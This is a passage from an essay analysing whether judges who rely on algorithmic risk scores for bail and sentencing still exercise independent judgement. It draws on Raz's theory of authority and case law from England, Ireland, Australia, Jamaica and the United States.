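A published reply argues that there is still condemnation in Joe's courtroom. Both judges can say the same words in open court, and neither the offender nor the public could tell the difference. Many judges feel nothing in particular about a petty theft, and some pity the thief, yet their sentences still condemn. Judges also condemn when a statute fixes the fine for shoplifting, or when they apply a three-strikes law they think unjust. Similarly, if a president apologised to a minority whom the state had wronged and an algorithm calculated the compensation,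 few people would call the apology fake for that reason.

The reply is persuasive about condemnation, since Joe can sincerely tell a burglar that he did wrong. But Joe cannot explain why the sentence is three years and not two, except by pointing to the program. A judge who imposes a fixed fine can at least point to a statute that legislators passed in public.

Assuming that the outcomes match is also a bigger assumption than it seems, because two equally good judges need not agree. Suppose that every case has one right answer, and that Judy and the program each find it nine times in ten. If their errors are independent, exactly one of them will be right in 18 cases out of 100. A man whom Judy sentences wrongly can read her reasons, look for the mistake and appeal, whereas a man whom Joe sentences wrongly has no reasons to read. Niall similarly argues that the validity of orders, and people's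 acceptance of them, cannot be separated from the process that produced them.

### When deference is reasonable

Joe has a better defence than matching outcomes. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that a person normally has good reason to accept an authority if she is likely to do what she ought to do more often by following its directives than by deciding for herself. She should then treat each directive as replacing the reasons that the authority was supposed to take into account, because weighing those reasons again would defeat the purpose of following the authority.

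Some invented numbers show why. A judge has to choose between release and detention in 100 cases. On her own she would be right in 80, and the tool would be right in 90. If their errors are independent, they disagree in 26 cases, and the tool is right in 18 of those. If she follows the tool only when she agrees with it, she is carrying out her own decisions, so she is right 80 times. If she always follows it, she is right 90 times. On these numbers, Joe's habit is rationally required.

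That leaves eight cases in which the tool is wrong and the judge is right. She could do better than 90 if she could pick some of them out, and Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones suggests how. If a long column of whole numbers includes a single decimal fraction, anyone can see that a whole-number total is wrong without doing the addition, even though the error may be tiny. Likewise, a judge who learns that a defendant missed his hearing because he was in hospital can see, without recalculating the tool's weights, that this is weak evidence that he will miss another.

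Raz's account also justifies less deference than Joe practises. The judge must have grounds for believing she will do better by following the tool, and Joe's program is only as good as a competent judge. Following it might save time or make sentences more consistent, but it would not make them more accurate. With a real tool, those grounds would have to come from validation and a track record. She must also defer only on questions that the tool's output addresses. A judge can accept the PSA's estimate of the risk of a new arrest without accepting anybody's view of how much risk justifies detention.

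Raz's account has a further limit for matters on which it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. People can disagree about whether bail is such a matter. A parliament that gives the decision to judges may simply want good decisions, and then judges have a reason to defer to a better tool. It may also want the defendant to face a person who will listen to him and answer for the result.

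### Film censors, a gravel pit and a star rating

English courts have long had to decide whether an official who holds a power has really used it. The textbook *Principles of Administrative Law* uses the heading "surrender of discretion" for both unlawful delegation and acting under dictation. The older cases are about cinemas, which an Act of 1909 let county councils license. Licensing was mainly for fire safety and similar matters, but the councils soon began to attach conditions about the films.

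In *Ellis v Dubowski* (1921), a condition barred the cinema from showing any film without a certificate from the British Board of Film Censors, an unofficial body that film-hire firms had appointed to protect their trade. An exhibitor showed a film without one. The High Court held the condition invalid because, according to the Kinematograph Year Book (1944), it replaced the licensing committee with another body whose "ipse dixit", or bare word, determined what cinemas could show. One of the judges, Sankey, suggested that the condition could instead ban uncertified films unless the licensing committee expressly allowed them.

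*Mills v London County Council* tested a condition of this kind. The best available account of the facts is a user's comment on the website Cinema Treasures. Harry Mills ran a cinema on the Old Kent Road, and in April 1924 he showed *Woman to Woman*, which the board had rated "A". He let in somebody under 16 without a parent or guardian. Magistrates fined him £5, and he lost his appeal. The board's opinion mattered as much to Mills as it had to the exhibitor in *Ellis*, but in London the council had kept the final say. Its rule, as printed in *Censorship of cinematograph films* (1929), banned showing films that the board had not passed without the council's written consent. By 1934 most county councils used similar wording, according to a government answer in Hansard's *cinematograph films london censorship*.

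The power to make a final decision may mean little if nobody uses it. Raymond Blackburn, a London resident who objected to pornographic films, made this complaint to the Court of Appeal in *Regina v. Greater London Council, Ex parte Blackburn and Another* (1976). The council admitted that it had never banned a film that the British Board of Film Censors had passed. In 1975, the board passed 400 feature films at the first attempt. If the council would have objected to one film in a hundred, at random, there would be about a 2 per cent chance that it would object to none of the 400. This suggests that either the two bodies had almost identical tastes or the council was not checking the films.

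The judges nevertheless held that the reliance was lawful, because the council's rules preserved its power to disagree. Lord Denning, who presided, said the council could treat the board as an adviser but should exercise its own judgement whenever an exhibitor or a member of the public brought a film before it.

Blackburn won on a different ground. The council had once overruled the board to allow a film called *More about the Language of Love*. A jury later took 20 minutes to convict the exhibitors of showing an indecent film. The council had asked whether the film would "deprave and corrupt" its audience, but the legal test for films was indecency. So an official who rejects advice may be exercising her own judgement on the wrong question, and a judge who overrules a risk score can make the same mistake.

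*Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970) shows that an official can keep the final say and still fail to exercise independent judgement. A company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The local authority refused permission, and the company appealed to the housing minister. His policy was to refuse such appeals unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The agriculture minister objected, so the housing minister refused the appeal. Mr Justice Willis quashed the decision. The housing minister was free to have a policy and to give farming great weight, but he had made the agriculture minister's objection conclusive. The agriculture minister had therefore in effect decided an appeal that Parliament had entrusted to the housing minister.

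A later dispute concerned the Audit Commission's ratings of English councils. The Commission had a rule that any council with no stars for social services, which another inspectorate awarded, must be rated "weak" overall. The London borough of Ealing had enough points for "good" but no stars, so it fell two grades. The High Court ruled for Ealing in 2005. Community Care, a news service for social workers, quoted the judge's description of the downgrade as "an automatic consequence of someone else's decision". According to Cirell and Bennett, in *The CPAs Achilles heel*, he held that a body with a statutory power to make a judgement must normally apply its own mind to the questions that determine the result.

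The Court of Appeal reversed this within months in *Audit Commission for England and Wales v Ealing London Borough Council*, finding no unlawful delegation. It reasoned that the commission must have known how the inspectorate weighted its findings and must have adopted those weightings as its own. In *Curtain falls on Ealing review*, Cirell and Bennett (2005) object that the commission had never argued this. Cirell had advised Ealing, so he was hardly neutral, but the objection is fair because the court had no evidence that the commission had actually thought this.

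Secrecy would be a problem even on the Court of Appeal's generous approach, because a judge cannot adopt weightings that a tool's owner refuses to show her. A judge who uses the PSA, by contrast, can read its points table, so one might reasonably treat her as having accepted it. These rulings bind councils and ministers, and a defendant would usually challenge a judge's decision by an ordinary appeal. But a judge's use of a risk score raises the same underlying question of whether the person with the power to decide made the decision.

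### Four conditions

The cases and the philosophy together suggest that a judge who uses a risk score exercises independent judgement if she meets four conditions:

1. She has the power to depart from the score or its recommendation.
2. She is ready to depart when there is a reason to.
3. She understands enough about the score to recognise such a reason.
4. She can defend the reasons for her decision, and they are the reasons that moved her.

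The council in *Ellis* had given up the power to depart. The housing minister in *Lavender* could still have made an exception to his own policy, but he was not ready to do so. A judge must meet stricter conditions than English law required of the film censors. The council in Blackburn's case could leave almost every film to the board, perhaps because a wrong certificate does not put anyone in prison.

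Readiness is hard to observe from outside. A judge who finds a reason to depart in one case out of 20, on average, has a 36 per cent chance of finding none in her next 20 cases. Her record for the month might then look the same as Joe's. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if their records still matched after 500 cases, but the count would not show why she agreed. Frequent departures prove little either, because a judge who overrules every score she dislikes may have no good reason to.

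How much a judge needs to understand is more controversial. The Victorian commission says that a judge who uses AI to help exercise a discretion must understand "exactly how results are produced", while court staff who use it for administrative work may not need to know how it functions if they can check the result. This distinction is sound, because a judge cannot check a prediction on the day she relies on it. But "exactly" is too high a standard, since courts rely on laboratory tests that few judges could explain in detail. To recognise a reason for departing from a score, a judge needs the results of the earlier checks on inputs, outcome and error rates, none of which requires source code.

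Judges were required to give reasons long before risk assessment software existed. Niall quotes Sir Frank Kitto, a former judge of Australia's highest court, who wrote that the reasoning behind a decision "must itself be exposed to the light of day". Kitto thought that publishing reasons protects people from arbitrary judges and judges from unfounded suspicion. This works only if the published reasons are the real ones. A judge could follow the software's score but justify the decision by the seriousness of the charge, and an appeal court might never notice.

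### Five judges and one defendant

Take again the man of 22 whom the police arrested for stealing a car. He scores 4 for missed hearings and 5 for new arrests, and in Boone County the grid recommends the highest level of supervision. Five judges could handle his case in these ways:

| What the judge does | Power to depart | Ready to depart | Understands enough | Can defend her reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
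| Weighs the score as one item of evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accepts the estimate of risk and decides for herself what to do about it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Follows the recommendation unless someone gives her a reason not to | Yes | Yes | If she knows how the grid works | Usually |
| Receives a secret score and would depart from it if she saw a reason | Yes | Yes | No | Only where the score made no difference |
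| Signs whatever the report recommends | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

A judge who weighs the score as one item of evidence might notice that the man had a good excuse for his missed hearing and lives with an aunt who will drive him to court. She may still order the weekly check-ins that the grid recommends. Agreeing with the grid does not make her judgement less independent, since she would have decided otherwise on different facts.

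Her colleague who accepts the estimate defers on a question of fact, much as Raz recommends. She starts from Boone County's rearrest rate for people with his score, 26 per cent, and doesn't try to improve on it. She still makes the value judgement herself, asking whether that chance of a new arrest, quite possibly for something minor, justifies making a young man report every week.

A judge who waits for someone to give her a reason is roughly like the London council, which could leave films to the board until somebody complained. Her approach can work well if the defendant has a lawyer who has read the scoring manual. But film distributors had money at stake and knew how to appeal, while a defendant may have no lawyer and only a few minutes in front of the judge. If nobody is likely to speak up for him, she has to look for reasons herself, or her readiness to depart from the assessment will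 rarely make a difference.

*Loomis* reserves the final say for the judge, but when a score is secret, even a judge with the right attitude often cannot tell when to depart from it. She can depart because of something the score obviously does not include, such as a job offer that arrived this morning. But if she hears that the defendant has unstable housing, she cannot tell whether the score already includes it. She therefore risks counting it against him twice if she adds weight for it, and leaving it out altogether if she does not.

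A judge who signs everything is in the same position as Joe, except that her program is worse. Even if she understands the PSA very well, her understanding makes no difference, because nothing she knows could change what she signs. This is the case that most resembles *Lavender*. European data protection law has a separate test for when such a score is itself the decision.

### A ban on probability scores in bail cases

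Some judges would not let any of the five see a score. On 28 November 2026 DY Chandrachud, a former Chief Justice of India, told a legal technology conference that AI must not decide bail or other questions of liberty on the basis of probability scores. Jha, in *Bail can't be based on probability scores*, reports five tests that Chandrachud set for AI in courtrooms, all of which a tool must pass to be used there. Humans must keep control of judicial decisions, and courts must not use AI-based probability scores where personal liberty is at stake. Courts must also tell litigants when AI has played a part in their cases, make sure the technology reaches people without digital access, and protect sensitive data in secure systems and sovereign databases.

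The ban on scores is stricter than the four conditions, since it would apply even to a judge who treats the score as one modest piece of evidence and explains why she departed from it. Its main advantage is that others can enforce it, because they can check whether a score was in the file but not whether a judge was ready to change her mind. A ban would also spare the defendant from having to argue why he differs from the other people in his risk band.

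Bail often depends on whether the defendant will come back to court or commit another offence, so a judge without a risk score still has to predict, and she will do so by instinct. Her instinct has no published error rate, and no lawyer can check how she reached her prediction. She may be more or less accurate than the tool. Banning the tool without comparing the two makes sense only if a prediction from other people's records is the wrong kind of reason for locking someone up, however accurate it is. Anyone who believes that should also object to the judge's instinct, in so far as it rests on defendants she remembers from earlier cases.

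The scope of such a ban is also unclear. Pennsylvania's random forest is machine learning by any definition, but the PSA is a checklist that produces a scaled number rather than a probability. If the ban covers only AI, narrowly defined, it would allow checklists, including confidential ones like the early Arizona grid, which no defendant could have challenged. If it covers every statistical estimate, it would also exclude the PSA, which a judge can check more easily than almost any other tool.

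## The indirect-transfer argument, premise by premise

A judge who never exercises independent judgement has not necessarily handed her job to anyone else. If she decided bail by tossing a coin, nobody would say that the mint had become the court. The argument about indirect transfer goes further, because it claims that somebody else now does the judging. It has six premises:

1. The law reserves a decision, such as bail, to a court.
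2. The decision turns on how dangerous a person is.
3. In practice, a risk assessment tool answers that question.
4. The court cannot check the answer.
5. Another body fixed the tool's questions, weights and cut-offs.
6. Whoever settles the decisive question exercises the function.

The conclusion is that the court's function has passed to the body that built the tool.

Formal delegation is a legal act that gives one body's power to another, such as a statute that lets a minister set prison terms. An indirect transfer is harder to spot. The function shifts in practice while the law still names the court as the decider, so there may be no document to challenge. The body that takes on the function may be part of the executive (the government and its agencies) or a company. If it is a company, American law has a further doctrine on private delegation, but the six premises stay the same.

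### Whose decision is it, and does it depend on danger?

The Irish case of *Deaton v Attorney General* strongly supports the first premise. A customs law of 1876 let tax officials, the Revenue Commissioners, choose the penalty a court would impose on an offender. In December 1962 the Irish Supreme Court held this unconstitutional. The principal judgment in *Ellis v Minister for Justice and Equality & Ors* (2019) reproduces the central passage of *Deaton*, in which Chief Justice Ó Dálaigh called the selection of punishment "an integral part of the administration of justice". He thought people needed an independent judge to protect them from the government at sentencing as much as at trial.

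But the law does not reserve every decision about dangerous people to a court. When a prison refuses leave or a board refuses parole, officials make the decision and the court only reviews it. A tool's builder therefore cannot take the decision from the court, but the court could still lose the review. If the official relied on a risk band that the judge cannot test, the judge may approve the decision without having examined the reason for it. In those cases, the first premise should be that the law reserves the *review* to a court.

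The second premise is plainly true of some decisions. Spanish law lets a judge grant a protective order to a woman who reports violence by a partner only if there are signs of an offence and an "objective situation of risk" to her. The criminologist Daniel Varona (2024), in *Algoritmos e inteligencia artificial en el sistema de justicia penal*, points out that the word "objective" requires the judge to make a prediction. If the law required only a subjective risk, the judge would only need to ask the woman whether she was afraid. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, Stern, a judge of the New South Wales Court of Appeal, also regards assessing risk as a substantive task for courts.

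The obvious objection is that risk is usually one factor among several. Sentencing judges also consider how serious the crime was and how much the offender was to blame, and Varona argues that these principles should make courts especially cautious about using predictions to set punishment. Pruss (2021) reports in *Mechanical Jurisprudence and Domain Distortion* that the sentencing judge in *Loomis* insisted he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS scores. If he was right, the scores made no difference to the sentence.

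However, the number of factors is a poor guide to which one matters. Suppose 100 women apply for protective orders, 95 of them can show signs of an offence, and a tool rates 40 of those 95 as being at risk. If the judge grants orders to those 40, she refuses five applications for lack of an offence and 55 for lack of risk. The legal test has two parts, but the second accounts for 55 of the 60 refusals. By contrast, when a murderer must receive a life sentence, no score can affect which sentence the judge passes. The second premise therefore holds for many decisions about protective orders and detention before trial, and much less often for sentencing.

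### Does the tool answer the question?

Catalonia seems to offer good evidence for the third premise. Varona reports that a medium or high rating from RisCanvi was normally enough for the prosecutor to challenge any prison leave. He worries that people will give up responsibility for their decisions because they assume a machine's high-risk rating must have some basis.

The example supports the premise less well on a closer reading. The prosecutors were challenging leave that the prison's treatment board and the supervising judge had already granted. The prosecutors seem to have treated RisCanvi as decisive, but the board and the judge had reached a different view, much as the Barcelona court did when it released a medium-risk prisoner for three days.

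Defenders of risk tools generalise from cases like these, arguing that judges still answer the question because they may depart from a score. That shows that judges have the legal power to decide, but not that they exercise it. In *The Inscrutable Code*, Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards (2025) define automated decision-making broadly enough to include a system that recommends a single outcome, even if a human may reject it. They also observe that human decisions can become automated when officials work through a checklist and ignore anything relevant that is not on it. A judge who approaches a report in that way is no longer exercising the right to depart from the score.

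As Pruss says, whether judges do this is an empirical question. Pruss cites early research from Kentucky in which judges overrode low scores to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for white ones, so they were not simply following the tool. Even if a judge always agreed with a tool, the rate of agreement would overstate its influence. The invented judge who was right in 80 cases out of 100, and whose tool was right in 90, would have disagreed with it in 26 if she had decided alone. If she follows the tool in every case, it changes those 26 outcomes. In the other 74, the defendant gets the same result he would have got from her alone, although he may still complain that nobody thought about his case.

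### Can the court check the answer?

Varona also supports the fourth premise. When Catalan prisons began to use RisCanvi, supervising judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers received no detailed information about it, and the rating still comes with no statement of its reliability. Mackenzie-Gray Scott and Edwards describe a similar problem in Britain, where they find both Parliament and the courts poorly equipped to scrutinise the government's automated systems.

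The premise that "the court cannot check the answer" is false as a general claim. Checking the inputs, the outcome and the error rates needs no technical skill. The premise is true only of tasks that do, such as checking whether complex software applies its own formula correctly.

The premise also does not distinguish a judge who asks for the error rates and is refused by the tool's owner from a judge who never asks. A defendant may be no better off before the second judge, but that judge could recover her function by asking for the error rates. The first judge can keep hers by giving the score no weight. She then has to predict without it, perhaps less accurately, but the decision is certainly hers. Opacity therefore transfers a court's function only if the judge relies on the score anyway or the law requires her to.

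### A general rule or a judgment about one person?

Judges rarely build tools, so nobody disputes the fifth premise as literally stated. The important question is whether the builders' choices belong to the judicial function. In *How do 'technical' design-choices made when building algorithmic decision-making tools*, Yeung and Harkens (2023) argue that some of these choices have constitutional importance. Criminal trials require proof beyond reasonable doubt because convicting an innocent person is considered worse than acquitting some guilty people. A tool's cut-off distributes errors in the same way, so in their view a tool that informs decisions about liberty must respect the presumption of innocence. Developers tend to regard such questions as outside their job.

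Their example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, used until recently to help decide which arrested people to offer a four-month rehabilitation programme. Anyone who completed the programme avoided prosecution and a criminal record. HART used 34 predictors to sort people into three bands, and only those in the middle band could take part. The high band was for people predicted to commit a violent offence within two years, and the low band was for those predicted to commit no offence at all in that time. Someone had to decide that a "serious" offence meant a violent one, and that decision helped determine who could avoid prosecution, although police officers rather than judges used the result.

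Yeung and Harkens make a similar point about the outcome a tool predicts. HART's developers described it as predicting offences, but they had built it from arrest data. If a statute requires a decision-maker to consider whether someone will commit an offence, a prediction of arrest may not be legally relevant. Whoever substitutes arrest for offending has in effect interpreted the statute.

The objection to this argument is that building a tool looks more like legislating than judging. The researchers who designed the PSA were not judging any individual when they assigned points for being young. Ó Dálaigh drew the same distinction in *Deaton*. Parliament may state a general rule, even one that fixes the penalty, and the courts apply it to individuals. On that view, a points table leaves the judging to judges.

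American sentencing guidelines strengthen the objection. Under a 1984 law, a federal commission wrote a grid of 258 boxes, which Pruss says mechanically determines how severe a sentence should be. According to the Federal Judicial Center, lawyers for a defendant named Mistretta argued that the commission interfered with one of the most basic parts of a judge's work, and objected that the president could appoint and remove its members. In *Mistretta v United States* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the challenge eight to one. If a commission may write rules that largely dictate sentences, it is hard to see how a points table that merely informs a bail decision could usurp the judge.

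Pruss replies that guidelines and risk tools differ in kind. Guidelines stay within sentencing, whereas a risk tool brings a person's predicted future guilt into the punishment for his present crime. Using one therefore assumes that punishment is meant to control crime. This is a good reason to worry about risk scores in sentencing, but it doesn't show that anyone other than the judge is sentencing. Pruss concedes that judges considered the risk of reoffending long before such tools existed.

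A better reply relies on the Court's grounds in *Mistretta*, where it approved an expert body that sat within the judicial branch and worked under significant direction from a statute. The ruling does not suggest that the same power may pass by default to whoever wrote the software. But this reply changes the complaint, because if the designers have been making general rules without authority, the institution that has lost power may be the legislature rather than the court.

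The objection also fits some parts of a tool better than others. Weights are closest to scientific findings, at least if the developers estimated them honestly. Producing them is like making a thermometer, which does not involve diagnosing anyone. The cut-off and the choice of outcome are decisions about how to treat people, like an employer's decision to count 37.5 degrees as a fever and send people home on that basis. Other tools contain judgements about the individual, as when a prison officer rates whether a prisoner accepts responsibility for his crime. That rating is one official's opinion of one man, not the product of a general rule, so the comparison with legislation fails if the court cannot question it.

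### Does the adviser become the judge?

The argument depends most on its sixth premise. *Lavender* seems to support this premise, because the court treated the agriculture minister as if he had in effect made the decision about the gravel pit, even though the housing minister signed it.

A later English case shows that the premise is too strong as it stands. Until 2002 the home secretary decided the minimum time a convicted murderer would spend in prison as punishment. The trial judge and the Lord Chief Justice, England's most senior judge, each sent him a recommendation. When the House of Lords decided *R (on the application of Anderson) v Secretary of State* (2002), Lord Bingham noted that in recent years the home secretary had followed the judges in a large majority of cases, but he still described the judges as advisers and said that the minister had the power to decide. According to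 the summary in *Regina v Secretary of State for the Home Department Ex parte Anderson*, the law lords looked at the substance of the procedure, found that the minister was sentencing, and held that only a court may do that.

An adviser takes over a decision only where the person with the power to decide would have accepted the opposite advice just as readily. Usually following the advice is not enough. If it were, the judges would already have been sentencing most murderers, and the problem would have been confined to the few cases in which the minister disagreed with them. The better explanation is that the minister kept the decision because he considered the advice and could reject it, as he did when he increased Anderson's term. The housing minister in *Lavender*, by contrast, had bound himself to accept whatever objection arrived.

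#### The comparison with human experts

Without that restriction, the argument would also rule out much of what courts have always done. A judge may detain someone because a psychiatrist considers him dangerous, or convict him because a laboratory matched his blood to a stain. She cannot repeat the laboratory's work, and other people set its methods and its threshold for a match. If whoever settles the decisive question exercises the judicial function, then courts were transferring that function to hospitals and laboratories long before they used risk assessment software.

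Varona and Stern both make comparisons of this kind. Varona says people should not demand from artificial intelligence what they do not demand from human intelligence, since police searches and judicial decisions are often far from transparent. Stern adds that juries are black boxes too. They give no reasons, and nobody can test whether they followed the judge's directions. Juries show that a legal system can tolerate opacity, but they are not an example of a transfer, because the law itself gives them the verdict, so psychiatrists and laboratories are harder cases for the argument.

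One answer is that a defence lawyer can cross-examine a psychiatrist, asking how long she spent with the defendant, whether she knew about his new job, and what would change her mind. She may then revise her opinion in front of the judge. A lawyer cannot cross-examine a risk tool. Its developer can come to court and explain the weights, but he has never met the defendant.

The answer only partly succeeds. Cross-examination can expose a bad expert, but only if the lawyer acts on the weaknesses she notices, and in Chorn and Kovera's experiment noticing them made no difference. Some human opinions also reach the court only on paper, with no author to question. And with a public checklist, the lawyer can change the defendant's age from 22 to 23 and see exactly what happens to his score, which is a check no psychiatrist could offer.

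Cross-examination therefore does not separate people from software, because it is one form of scrutiny, and a court can scrutinise some tools better than it can scrutinise some psychiatrists. Anyone who relies on this answer has to accept that a judge who always adopts the conclusion of a hospital report, without asking how its author reached it, has the same problem as a judge who always adopts a secret score. I do not think that is absurd, but it means the argument is no longer specifically about algorithms.

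The other answer is that a tool repeats one error across thousands of cases. Suppose 100 psychiatrists each assess 100 people a year, and each has a 5 per cent chance of holding some mistaken belief that makes all her assessments wrong. On average, five of them will hold it and 500 of the 10,000 assessments will be wrong. If the psychiatrists are independent, it is very unlikely that even 15 will share the mistake. Now suppose one tool makes all 10,000 assessments and has the same 5 per cent chance of containing the mistake. The average is still 500, but either none of the assessments will be wrong or all of them will.

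Repetition also makes errors harder to notice. A second psychiatrist may disagree with the first, whereas running the same tool again produces the same score. But someone who does find the fault can correct it everywhere at once, as with the swapped formulas in the Dutch tool OxRec. Laboratories can also repeat a mistake for years if their standard method is faulty, so the difference between tools and human experts is one of degree.

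This is a good reason for courts to check a tool more carefully than a single witness. It does not help to prove that the tool's builder has become the judge, because it concerns how much damage an error does, not who made the decision. It even weakens that claim, because the more cases a single choice governs, the more it resembles a general rule rather than a judgment about one person. Of the two answers, only the one about scrutiny supports the conclusion, and only against tools and experts that nobody has questioned.

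### What constitutional law forbids

Courts in several countries have struck down attempts to transfer judicial power. These rulings concern statutes, but in some of them the courts considered the law's effect as well as its wording.

*Deaton* already covers a judge who pronounces a punishment that somebody else has chosen. The judgment distinguished selecting a sentence from imposing it, and held that the executive could do neither. After the ruling, the choice of penalty belonged to the court on conviction, according to the Irish parliamentary record (Oireachtas, *Customs Consolidation Act, 1876*, 1963). The transfer argument has difficulty relying on *Deaton* because courts were legally bound to impose whichever penalty the Revenue Commissioners selected, whereas no judge has to accept a probation officer's recommendation.

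Jamaica's Gun Court Act of 1974 went further than the Irish customs law. It prescribed indefinite detention at hard labour for certain firearms offences. Only the Governor-General, advised by a Review Board, could end the detention, and most of the board's members were not qualified to exercise judicial power, as LawTeacher's *Hinds v The Queen* (2021) explains. The convicting court could recommend a term, and the board had to consider the recommendation but did not have to follow it, according to notes on the case in the law blog *public law syllabus in depth look at* (2007).

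The Privy Council in London, which heard the appeal from Jamaica, held in December 1975 that this was unconstitutional, with two of its five judges dissenting in part or whole. Lord Diplock, quoted in *Hinds and other v The Queen*, reasoned that Parliament may fix one punishment for everyone who commits an offence, or set a range, but may not transfer to an executive body the discretion to decide how severely to punish an individual. A court with a risk tool is in the reverse position because it receives the recommendation and makes the decision. So on its face, *Hinds* permits the arrangement that critics of risk tools attack.

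The Privy Council has also stopped the executive from choosing a sentence indirectly. In Mauritius, an officer of the executive could decide which court would try a defendant, and one of the courts could impose only the death penalty. The officer did not pass or recommend a sentence, but choosing that court determined it. According to the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association's summary, *Mohammed Mukhtar Ali & Shaik Murtuza Ali Haji Gulam Rasool v The Queen* (1992), the judges set aside the death sentence because the statute breached the separation of powers. Although the officer's control over the sentence was indirect, it still came from a statute.

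An Irish case suggests that the transfer need not come from parliament. In *State (P. Woods) v Attorney General* (vLex), judges applied *Deaton* to a criminal court's order that had let people outside the administration of justice determine how long a man would be detained. The state appealed, so the ruling is less secure authority than *Deaton*. It also concerned a written order letting others decide, and a judge who silently follows a score issues no such order.

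#### Motorcycle gangs in South Australia

The ruling closest to the transfer argument is Australian. A 2008 South Australian law let the state's attorney-general declare an organisation a risk to public safety if he was satisfied that its members associated for serious crime. If the police then applied for a control order against a member, the Magistrates Court had to make one. The order restricted whom the person could meet, and breaking it could lead to five years in prison.

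In May 2009 the attorney-general declared the Finks Motorcycle Club. Eleven days later the court made an order against Donald Hudson. The police applied for another against Sandro Totani, and the two men challenged the law. According to the High Court of Australia's summary, *State of South Australia v Totani & Anor* (2010), nobody had to show that either man had committed a crime or was likely to.

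In the High Court of Australia's *South Australia v Totani* (2010), the state argued that the court making the order still had a substantial role. It had to hear evidence about whether the person was a member, the person could contest it, and the court could decide some of the order's terms. Chief Justice French disagreed because the definition of a member was so broad that the attorney-general's declaration determined the result "for all practical purposes". He said the law gave "the neutral colour of a judicial decision" to what was mostly the work of the executive. A majority of the judges agreed that the law was invalid.

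The attorney-general's declaration closely resembles a secret risk score. He did not have to give the court reasons, and the court could not question the declaration's merits. His findings were about crimes by other members of the group, just as a risk band is based on what other people with similar records did. French's method is also well suited to a critic of risk tools, because he asked how the law operated in practice and considered the appearance of independence as well as the reality.

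But *Totani* does not forbid courts to rely on the executive. French accepted that a parliament may generally require a court to make an order when some condition is met, even if the condition depends on an official's decision. But a parliament may not subject the court to the executive's direction about what to decide. In South Australia, that direction came from the word "must". A law that obliged judges to detain everyone with a high score from a tool that the police controlled would be vulnerable on this reasoning, at least in Australia. The ruling does not hold that a judge who may disregard the score loses her independence by habitually following it.

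### The American quarrel over deference

In *Chevron v Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court told judges to accept a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was reasonable, even if they would have read the words differently. American lawyers have long argued about this surrender of judicial power. The law still named the courts as interpreters, and the courts created the practice of deferring themselves, without a statute ordering it. Of the examples here, this comes nearest to a transfer of power in practice without a transfer in law.

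Federal courts cited *Chevron* in more than 18,000 opinions, according to The Regulatory Review's *The End of the Chevron Era* (2024). The Supreme Court overruled it in June 2024 by six votes to two, with one justice taking no part. The Court held that courts must exercise their independent judgement in deciding whether an agency has acted within its authority, and may not defer to the agency merely because a statute is ambiguous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*.

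The two sides disagreed about who had taken power from whom. For the majority, as The Regulatory Review puts it, the ruling ended an era of judicial abdication, while the dissenters saw it as a power grab by judges. The two sides made different assumptions about the first premise. A court can abdicate only a power that belongs to it, so someone who thinks Congress meant agencies to fill the gaps in a statute will not see deference as a loss to the courts.

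*Loper Bright* shows that judges can recognise and reverse a transfer they brought about themselves, but it is a limited precedent for risk scores. The Court relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal courts review agencies and, as quoted by FindLaw, instructs courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". How likely a defendant is to miss his hearing is a question of fact, and a local judge who reads a PSA report is not reviewing a federal agency's legal interpretation.

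The reasoning does bear on the legal choices inside a tool. If a bail statute requires a judge to decide whether a defendant is dangerous, someone has to decide whether a new arrest for shoplifting counts as danger. A developer who trains a tool on all new arrests has decided that it does. By analogy with *Loper Bright*, the judge should decide that question herself. She could not decline because it is too technical, since the opinion, as *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* quotes it, states that "Congress expects courts to handle technical statutory questions". Once she has decided what the statute means by danger, the ruling leaves her free to accept the tool's estimate of its probability.

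### The narrowest version that survives

None of these authorities establishes that a court loses its function whenever it relies on a score it cannot check, and the objections show why that claim is too broad. A narrower one survives them:

*Where a court decides about someone's liberty mainly on the basis of risk, follows a tool's bands even when it hears a good reason not to, and has never examined the cut-off, the body that set the cut-off decides in the court's place how many harmless people to detain for each dangerous one.*

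On this version of the argument, one choice has moved away from the judge, who still makes the rest of the decision. The argument applies even if the tool is not secret, because a judge who ignores a published cut-off has examined it no more than a judge who cannot obtain it. It would also apply to a psychiatrist who drew the line between safe and dangerous for a court that never asked where it was. It also answers the objection about general rules. The choice is indeed general, and a legislature could have made it or the court could have adopted its own policy, but neither did.

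Researchers can test each part of the claim by observation. To find out whether a band affects decisions, they could compare people just above a cut-off with people just below it, such as defendants arrested shortly before and after their 23rd birthdays. If judges treat the two groups alike, the band has little effect on their decisions. A difference would not prove the claim, though, because a judge may have good reasons for giving the band some weight.

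The researcher would also need cases in which there was a strong reason to depart from the tool's assessment, such as a defendant having missed a hearing because they were in hospital. Someone must have put that reason to the judge, or the test would measure the quality of the defence. A court that usually departs in such cases is using the tool as advice, even if it agrees with the tool nearly all the time. A court that almost never departs in them is behaving like the housing minister in *Lavender*.

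Records should show whether the court ever adopted the cut-off as its own. Judges usually sit on the local teams that write the PSA's grids. If those judges saw the error rates, argued about them and chose the cut-off, the choice did not leave the judiciary entirely, although a colleague who applies the grid may know nothing about it. The claim that the choice left the judiciary is much more plausible if the only record is a vendor's manual or a ministry memorandum.

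The most direct test of the argument would be to see how a court's decisions changed when the cut-off moved. In the invented prison with 1,000 people due for release, the middle cut-off flagged 340 people and the low one flagged 535. Suppose a court had to approve each release, and the ministry switched from the middle cut-off to the low one without telling anyone why. If the number of people the court kept in prison rose from 340 to about 535, with no change in the prisoners or the law, the ministry would have decided about 195 cases. If the number stayed near 340, the judges would be making their own decisions, whatever the reports recommended. If it rose to 400, the ministry's choice would have changed about 60 outcomes, and the argument would hold only for those.

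## When the government builds the tool

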